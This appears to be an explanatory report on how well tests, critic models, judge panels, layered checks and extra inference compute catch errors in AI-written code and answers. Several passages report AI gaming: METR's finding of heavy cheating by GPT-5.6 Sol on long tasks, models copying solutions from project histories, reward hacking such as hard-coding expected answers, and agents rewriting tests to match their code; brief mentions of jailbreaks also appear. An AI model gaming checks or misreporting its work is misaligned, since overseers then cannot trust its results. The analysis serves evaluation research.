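Line coverage, one of two common measures of a test suite, is the share of a program's lines that run during at least one test. Low coverage is informative because no test can find a fault in a line that never runs, but high coverage is much less so. For example, a single test on 1–5 and 4–9 March runs every line of the faulty date function that always keeps the second end date, and the function passes. Coverage doesn't depend on what the tests check, so a test that ignored the result would score just as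 well. It also can't count lines that should exist but don't, such as the missing step for touching ranges.

Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on all of them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. For the date function, one mutant might keep the second end date instead of the later one. A test with one range inside another would catch it. Another mutant might merge ranges only if the second starts before the first ends, rather than on or before that day. Catching it requires a test where one range starts on the day another ends.

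The mutation score depends on which faults the tool plants, and it is calculated as if the original program were correct. Suppose the original keeps touching ranges separate, the tests pass only if it does, and one mutant merges them. That mutant does what the hotel wants, but it fails the tests, which raises the mutation score.

### How many planted faults models' tests catch

To avoid that problem, a benchmark needs a clear specification and a reference program that matches it. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides both for 165 open-source applications, with an average of 74 mutants each. Every mutant breaks one requirement in the specification. Agents see only the specification and are asked to write a complete test suite. A test is valid if the reference program passes it, and only valid tests count towards the mutation score.

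| Agent's model | Valid tests | Mutants caught | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The best agents understood the specifications well enough to write mostly correct programs and mostly valid tests, but their tests missed about half the planted faults. Mutation scores did not change when agents could run the reference program while writing the tests. The program gave them the right result for any input, so their main weakness must have been choosing inputs.

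In one example, the specification requires a command to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignores the second. Opus's test checked both paths and caught the fault, while Sol's checked only one. Sol's suites were also about a fifth the size of the reference suites. Raising Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost.

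These scores probably understate how well the tests would catch ordinary mistakes. The researchers refined the mutants to be hard to detect, and 73% of them fail exactly one test in the reference suite, whereas a typical bug may fail several. But narrow faults are also the ones a programmer's own checks are most likely to miss.

Even when 96% of generated tests are valid, a suite of 600 would contain about 23 wrong ones. A correct program would fail those tests, so a rule that requires passing every test would reject it. Someone then has to decide, for each failure, whether to change the program or the test. If an agent always changes the test, the suite will match whatever the program does and can no longer reveal existing faults.

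### Wrong programs that pass

Even tests written by people can be weak, as older problem sets show. In 2022, researchers read one accepted program for each of 50 problems and found that about 30% of those for HumanEval were wrong, as were 62% of those for an early version of CodeContests, a collection of contest problems built for the AlphaCode system. They then created more tests by altering existing inputs and dropped problems that still had too few tests. This raised the average from about 12 tests per problem to 204 and cut the share of wrong programs to 4%, although another 42% were too slow.

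To get the expected results for the new inputs, they ran 30 solutions known to be correct and kept an input only if all 30 agreed. A programmer writing a new function has no such solutions. HumanEval+ later added far more tests to HumanEval's problems, and these exposed enough wrong programs to change some models' rankings.

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts et al., 2026) measures how the number of tests affects acceptance of small Qwen models' solutions to contest problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reports a "false positive rate" of 86.3% after one test and 60.1% after ten. This appears to be the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are accepted. The model's programs passed only about 6% of the tests on average, so 86% of the wrong ones could not have passed a typical test.

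On that reading, more than half of the programs that passed ten tests were still wrong. By Bayes' rule, this is less surprising because so few of the model's programs were right to begin with.

Ten tests were still very useful. When a scoring model had to choose among 64 programs by reading them, its choice was correct 6.3% of the time. Discarding programs that failed any of the first ten tests raised this to 18.1%, and running the full suite gave 20.7%. The scoring model often missed one-character slips, such as the wrong division sign, which become obvious when the program runs. (The full suite also defined which programs were correct, so any errors it misses don't appear in these figures.)

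SWE-bench consists of reported problems from open-source software projects. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) cites a finding by Xia and colleagues that 7.8% of the repairs SWE-bench marked as solved failed the full test suites.

### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench has had more trouble with tests that reject correct work. A model receives a problem report and the project's code, but not the tests, which come from the developers' own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, and OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

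In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that were missing from the report. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked repairs to two others.

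The audit selected problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, and any flaws in the other 362 would add to that. These flaws matter a great deal for the highest scores. Once models solve most of the sound problems, flawed tests cause many of the remaining failures, and further gains may come from guessing what those tests require.

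GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the report didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. It passed because it had seen those notes in training, which wouldn't help it with a new project.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimates the overall share at about 30%. Most of the flaws would cause correct work to be rejected, but in some tasks the main fault was that the tests accept incomplete repairs.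 The agent review placed 4.1% of all tasks in this second group, and the engineers placed 9.4% there.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the whole set. Weak tests, lucky guesses and copying could each explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

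### Finding faults in the tests

A failed test shows that a program and a test disagree, but people tend to blame the program. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked agents to revive old software and to rebuild engineering programs from specifications, and graded the results with hidden tests. They found 28 defects in their own grading, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

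They found some of the defects by solving each task exactly as the specification instructed and checking whether the result passed. In four cases, the prescribed method could not reach the required accuracy. They found other defects when several models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. For example, three models produced identical currency figures, and the key included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement justifies checking the key but doesn't prove the key wrong. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the key, and the key was right.

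One of the false accepts came from a pass mark of 90%, which let a program get one of 13 circuit designs provably wrong and still receive full marks. The other was in a fluid-flow simulation task, where the grader used the error measure reported by the program instead of calculating it from the program's output. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass every check by using formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero.

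Liu and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that passing this task showed that models could write genuine simulations. The three strongest models had done so, but a program could pass without being a genuine simulation.

### Why a test weakens when a model learns to pass it

Passing a test is evidence that a program is correct because wrong programs usually fail. Training a model to pass the test changes which wrong programs it writes. Suppose training rewards every passing program equally and continues until the model writes only passing programs, in the same relative proportions as before. Any wrong programs it still writes are then ones the test doesn't catch.

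| | Ordinary tasks, before | Ordinary tasks, after | Hard tasks, before | Hard tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 97.2% | 1% | 20% |
| Wrong but passes | 2% | 2.8% | 4% | 80% |
| Wrong and fails | 28% | 0% | 95% | 0% |

Training reduces the model's error rate on ordinary tasks from 30% to 2.8%, but the test's false-accept rate rises from 6.7% to 100%, so it catches none of the remaining errors. The model also improves on the hard tasks, but 80% of its programs there are still wrong, and all the wrong ones pass. The result could be worse if a shortcut, such as storing the expected answers in the program, is easier to learn than the task.

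A developer can recover some of the lost information with new tests that weren't used in training. Liu and colleagues cite 2026 research that found gaps between models' results on visible and held-out tests in long coding tasks. But if the developer keeps using the new tests to choose between versions of the model, those tests will gradually become less informative too.

Gaming can also make a measurement hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it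 counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, according to R&D World, but removed so much data on long tasks that the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

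## Do a second model or several stacked checks catch what one misses?

If one model writes both the date function and its tests, both can contain the same misreading of the request. A developer can instead use a checker that didn't write the code. The simplest is a critic, a second model that reads the hotel's request and the function, then lists faults or rejects the function. In a panel, several models vote on whether to accept the function. Layered checks run one after another, such as a test suite, then a critic, then a person, and any of them can reject the function.

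Critics, panels and layered checks all rely on the checkers making different mistakes. A critic must notice faults that the original model missed, a panel's correct votes must outnumber its wrong ones, and at least one layer must catch each fault. If two checkers fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance, their errors are correlated, and the second checker adds less than it seems to.

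### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose *n* judges have similar error rates, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. Averaging *n* independent verdicts divides their variance, or random scatter, by *n*. With correlated errors, the variance shrinks only to (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* of a single judge's. A smaller panel of independent judges would have the same variance, and its size is

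effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and ρ = 0.44, this is 9/4.52, or about two votes. Adding more judges barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, and even a hundred such judges would count as only 2.2 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation of 0.44 on a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to pick the better of two answers. In the main test, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The last column below estimates how well the panel would have done if its members had erred independently.

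| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence follow? (main set) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Does the sentence follow? (second set) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Many sentence pairs in the main set are ambiguous, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and the figure was lowest on the task with the clearest answers.

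Using judges from different model families did little to reduce shared errors. The error correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 between models from the same one, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly changed the result. People also share errors, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent votes.

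Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found equally little benefit from combining small models as judges when the models were given the reference answer. The best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%.

Effective votes describe how much averaging steadies a verdict, but they don't give the panel's error rate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate that rate for an unlimited number of models. They assume that each question has a difficulty common to all models, and that each model also has its own luck. Adding models averages out the luck but leaves the difficulty. If every model has accuracy *α*, the error rate falls no lower than

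Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √ρ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Here ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying scores, so it isn't interchangeable with Kohli's figure. For models that are right 80% of the time, the floor is about 13% at ρ = 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured on medical questions. At ρ = 0.2 it would be 3%. As with repeated votes from one model, what remains is the share of questions that most voters get wrong.

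### Better models make more similar mistakes

More accurate language models tend to make more similar errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company also agreed more on their errors, but the link with accuracy held after the researchers controlled for company.

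Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this pattern, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. The 60% measures whether wrong answers match, but the reliability of a panel that only accepts or rejects depends on whether its models fail on the same questions, which is closer to what Kohli measured.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answers were mistaken. A weak critic could reject a stronger model's good work for the same reason.

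Shared errors can make a vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

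The researchers' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is slightly too strong. The vote scored almost ten percentage points above the 15 models' average of about 75%, and only four models did better alone. Someone who doesn't know which model is best could reasonably prefer the vote, but anyone with enough marked questions to find the best model would do better to use it.

Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and suggest that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

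### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people have returned to it now that language models make extra versions easy to produce. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, all three fail on one input in a billion.

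*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

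Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, eight or more programs would fail together only about once in five billion tests, even if each program failed on 1% of inputs, which is more than any of them did. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the paper's conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

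Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. People who work independently can therefore still make the same errors.

Experiments can't justify assuming that two versions fail independently at very high reliability either, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. By the rule of three, showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion inputs would take about three billion trials without a joint failure, as many as it takes to show the same failure rate for a single program.

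### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of wrong functions. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 2% of wrong functions are invisible to every check, perhaps because they leave touching date ranges apart and every check reads the request that way. To miss 10% overall, each check must then miss about 8.2% of the other wrong functions. The three together miss

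2% + 98% × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

This is about 20 times the figure for independent checks, and nearly all of it comes from the blind spot. The last column of the table assumes that each check also rejects 3% of correct functions, independently of the others.

| Number of checks | Wrong functions missed, independent | Wrong functions missed, 2% blind spot | Correct functions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
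| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 14.1% |

With the blind spot, the second check is well worth having. The third catches only about six more wrong functions in every 1,000, while it rejects another 28 correct ones, or fewer if the checks tend to reject the same correct functions. A developer who already has two checks would gain more from a different kind of check. For example, an employee at the hotel could look at a few merged bookings and see that the touching ranges are still separate.

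If a model writes wrong functions 10% of the time, then by Bayes' rule about 1.1% of the functions that pass one check are wrong. Three independent checks would reduce that to about 0.01%, but the blind spot keeps it at 0.25%. The two extra checks are still worth running, but a developer who multiplies the miss rates will think the error rate is about 20 times lower than it is.

### Approval by *k* of *n* checkers

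One way of stacking checks can, in principle, make bad outputs as rare as the developer likes. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have a checker judge each output *n* times and release it only if the checker approves at least *k* times. Otherwise the model writes a new output, which is checked the same way. They prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with the amount of computation, provided that the output the checker is most likely to approve is a good one.

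Suppose, for example, that the checker approves the best correct function 90% of the time and no wrong function more than 60% of the time. The developer sets the threshold at 75% of *n* calls. By Hoeffding's inequality, a wrong function passes with probability at most exp(−0.045*n*), and the same bound applies to the chance that the best correct one fails. This bound is about 1% for 100 calls and 0.01% for 200. Reducing it by another factor of ten takes about 51 more calls, and voting over runs of a randomised algorithm reduces error in a similar way. The condition here is easier to meet than the one for voting, because correct functions can be rare as long as the checker approves them more readily than wrong ones.

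Watts and Sokol tried the scheme on two tasks. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths question, and GPT-4o-mini answered incorrectly 62% of the time. Checking reduced this to 15.6% at about 6.6 times the cost. In the other, a prompt tricked a GPT-3.5 chatbot into revealing a password 22% of the time, and checking reduced this to 3.2%. The paper's stated threshold of four approvals out of six is probably a mistake, because its predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% match its formula only for three out of six. With four, the formula gives 3.7% and 0.35%.

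From the same data, Watts and Sokol estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion on the maths task would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer. They extrapolate from 100 sampled outputs. A wrong answer that makes up 3% of the model's outputs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in such a sample, and if the checker happened to favour that answer, more checks would select it. They warn that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible outputs.

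Each task also used a single prompt. In practice, the condition has to hold for every input, and the evidence on correlation suggests it often won't. On Kohli's panel, the label with the most votes, in effect the most approved one, was wrong for 28% of items in the main set and 7% of answer pairs. For those inputs, a larger panel of the same kind would make a wrong result more certain. The comparison is rough because Kohli used nine different models rather than repeated calls to one, but calls to a single model are likely to share even more errors.

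Answering only when all nine judges agreed would cut the error rate on Kohli's main set from 28% to 9%, but would leave two-thirds of the questions unanswered. The judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Judges can also be unanimously wrong in mathematics, as with the invalid proof that passed all 24 judgments by the Nemotron models.

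### Where a different checker helped

Combining models that add information to one another can reduce errors slightly. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues built a group one model at a time, choosing each for the information it added to the rest. Their best group had five models from four developers and an error rate of 16.3%. Picking the most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI, gave an error rate of 17.0%. On general knowledge, a group of six chosen for added information had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the most accurate models. Choosing models only for their differences worked less well on the medical questions because it brought in weak models.

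Larger improvements come from feedback that identifies what is wrong, so that the model can revise its output. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to write sets of four sentences describing events that ranged from plausible to implausible. Feedback from a separate evaluator raised the share of high-quality sets from 28.3% to 75.0%. But GPT-5.1 was also the main scorer, so some of the gain may come from fitting the sentences to that scorer's judgments. Those judgments agreed well with people's overall, but even the best evaluator was right on only 57% of the slightly implausible sentences.

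A second version can also help without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay and the crew use backup procedures. Swedish railways used a similar system that turned the signals red when its programs disagreed. This approach works without determining which program is right, but it requires a safe way to stop. It also can't detect an error when both programs make the same mistake.

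## Does more inference-time effort lower the error rate?

A developer can use more compute to produce the answer instead of adding checkers. They can sample more answers, let the model reason for longer, or divide the task into smaller steps and repeat each one. All three have lowered error rates in experiments, and one system used small steps to complete more than a million moves without a mistake. But extra samples help only if there is a way to pick out the right one, and longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse.

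### Why coverage rises slowly

Suppose a model asked for a difficult date function writes a correct one 10% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Coverage requires only one correct answer, so on a single problem it approaches 100% very quickly as attempts increase, but the average over many problems rises much more slowly. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the share of problems left unsolved fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts.

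Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Let *p* be the model's chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt. The probability that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is close to e^(−*kp*) when *p* is small. The problems still unsolved after *k* attempts are therefore mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, and the average across problems depends on how many of these there are.

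Suppose that, near zero, the density of problems with success probability *p* is *C* × *p*^(α−1), where *C* and α are positive constants. Averaging over all the problems gives

average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−*kp*) × *C* × *p*^(α−1) d*p*

Substituting *u* = *kp* moves everything that depends on *k* outside the integral:

average failure ≈ *C* × *k*^(−α) × ∫ e^(−*u*) × *u*^(α−1) d*u*

The remaining integral is a constant, so average failure falls as *k*^(−α). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, average failure follows such a power law only if the density near zero has this shape.

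The table compares a single problem with two sets of problems. In the first set, every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally common (α = 1). In the second, low probabilities are more common (α = 1/2).

| Attempts | One problem, *p* = 10% | Many problems, α = 1 | Many problems, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% unsolved | 50% unsolved | 67% unsolved |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
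| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The last two columns follow a power law, like the one Barak described for neural networks. Randomised algorithms avoid this because, unlike language models, they have a minimum success probability that holds for every input. If a language model has no chance of solving some problems, its average failure rate can't fall below those problems' share of the total.

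Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on records of repeated jailbreak attempts. The explanation also fits one result that had not followed a power law. Attackers got Llama 3 8B to comply with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. Because there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline, the share of requests still refused fell faster than any power law.

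### Resampling until the tests pass

High coverage helps little unless the developer can tell which answer is right. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of voting barely improved while coverage kept rising. For code, a common alternative to voting is to run tests on each program and return the first program that passes.

Stroebl and colleagues estimated how accurate models of different strengths would be if they could resample without limit until a program passed the original tests. They used at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They based the estimates on how many of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the larger hidden ones.

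For a single problem, let *p* be the chance that a program is correct and *f* the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If the tests accept every correct program, unlimited resampling returns a correct one with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

This is again Bayes' rule for accepted outputs, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With *f* = 5%, the ceiling is about 90% when *p* is 30%, 51% when *p* is 5%, and 9% when *p* is 0.5%. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but a program that passes on the thousandth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

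If a stronger model's accuracy on one attempt is above a weaker model's ceiling, the weaker model can never match it by resampling. Many of the weaker models in the study could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on one attempt, even with resampling. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

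Over a mixture of easy and hard problems, accepted programs also become less trustworthy as attempts continue. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval with a simple model. On 58% of problems it is right 87% of the time, and on the other 42% it is right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those figures imply the following results:

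| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems. Later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. Going from five attempts to an unlimited number adds about two correct programs and about three wrong ones per 100 problems.

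Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts, and if it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one.

Stroebl and colleagues did the same calculation with their actual samples, ignoring the computation used. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was set high enough, it was better not to use the model at all. The best limit was often below ten, but it was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers could not explain why. If wrong programs do no harm, extra attempts don't make the result worse.

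These experiments used models from before 2025 and tests written by people. The ceiling formula also applies to newer models, but a better model has a higher *p* and therefore a higher ceiling.

### Choosing an answer by repeated verification

Unlike a fixed test suite, a model can give different verdicts on the same output, so a developer can ask for many verdicts and use the average as a score. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then judged each solution up to 50 times. Before each verdict, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting steps and looked for errors. If the top-scoring solutions had similar scores but different answers, it compared them in pairs, focusing on where they diverged.

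| Problem set | Right with one answer | Right by voting over 200 | Right by verification | At least one of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Verification did better than voting on all four sets. It also outscored o1-preview, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length, slightly on three sets and by a wider margin on MATH. On one question from AIME, a mathematics competition, the correct answer was 601. Only one of the 200 solutions reached it, while 124 gave 1. Voting could not have chosen 601, but that solution's average verification score was 98%, and no wrong answer scored above 76%.

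Drawing more samples also made it easier for the verifier to choose a correct answer. Among questions where at least one sampled answer was correct, accuracy rose with the number of samples, even though the verifier had more wrong answers to reject. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of samples is more likely to include a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to verify than a correct solution with gaps.

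The model still failed to select many of the correct answers it produced. This happened on 28 questions in MATH and 40 in LiveBench Reasoning. Coverage is misleading for LiveBench Reasoning, though, because some of its questions ask for three yes-or-no answers, so 200 random guesses would almost certainly include the right combination.

The full procedure would cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time, or about $200 if the model first screened out weak solutions. Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of four questions on a 15-question exam could easily shrink in another run. On one group of 44 Olympiad questions, verification got 10 right and voting got 11.

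The gains are compatible with the resampling ceiling because the two methods select solutions differently. Resampling stops at the first program that passes, even if it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues scored the whole pool before choosing, so a wrong solution caused an error only if it scored higher than every correct one.

Zhao and colleagues also tested other models on difficult solutions left over from their experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 22.5% of the wrong solutions with a single verdict, but only 17.5% with a vote over five verdicts. Voting raised o1-preview's figure from 68.8% to 79.4%. As with voting on answers, voting on verdicts made a verifier more accurate if it was usually right and less accurate if it was usually wrong.

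### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it gives a single answer. This often helps, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests for TestSuiteBench and when Qwen3 solved mathematics problems in Althoubi's experiments.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one test of nine models, they varied how much reasoning they asked for. In another, they set no reasoning length, sampled five answers per question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

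In one task, the model reads a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", followed by irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractions were pieces of Python code instead, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady with the probabilities and improved with more reasoning on the Python version. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop. With five distractions, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%.

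In their written reasoning, models reached the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details. They also treated easy questions as famous hard ones. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Some models began solving the birthday problem instead of answering "one". Adding distractions made o3 more accurate on such questions, apparently because the distractions made the famous problem harder to recognise.

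Longer reasoning can also lead a model to give less weight to useful evidence. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to predict students' grades from their habits, more reasoning led it to rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

Comparing shorter and longer answers gives weaker evidence than the experiments that set the amount of reasoning. A model may write more because it is already failing to solve the problem, so the length may be a symptom of the error. This could explain why, on logic puzzles, longer answers were consistently less accurate when the models chose the length, while asking for more reasoning had mixed effects. But Claude Opus 4 also got worse on the fruit questions when the researchers asked it to reason for longer, so length was not only a symptom.

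Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on the ordinary arithmetic tests that Gema and colleagues tried, so longer reasoning harms accuracy only for some models on some tasks. All nine models they tested came out in the first half of 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Training can also change how reasoning length affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound and did much worse as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised unnecessary length, reasoning improved the model's accuracy, which peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning.

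### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence that extra effort lowers the error rate comes from a task with very small steps. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks takes at least 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) moves. When earlier researchers asked reasoning models to write out entire solutions, the models almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

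In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) sent a separate request for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system put both into the next prompt. No request contained the full history, so a long record of earlier moves could not confuse the model.

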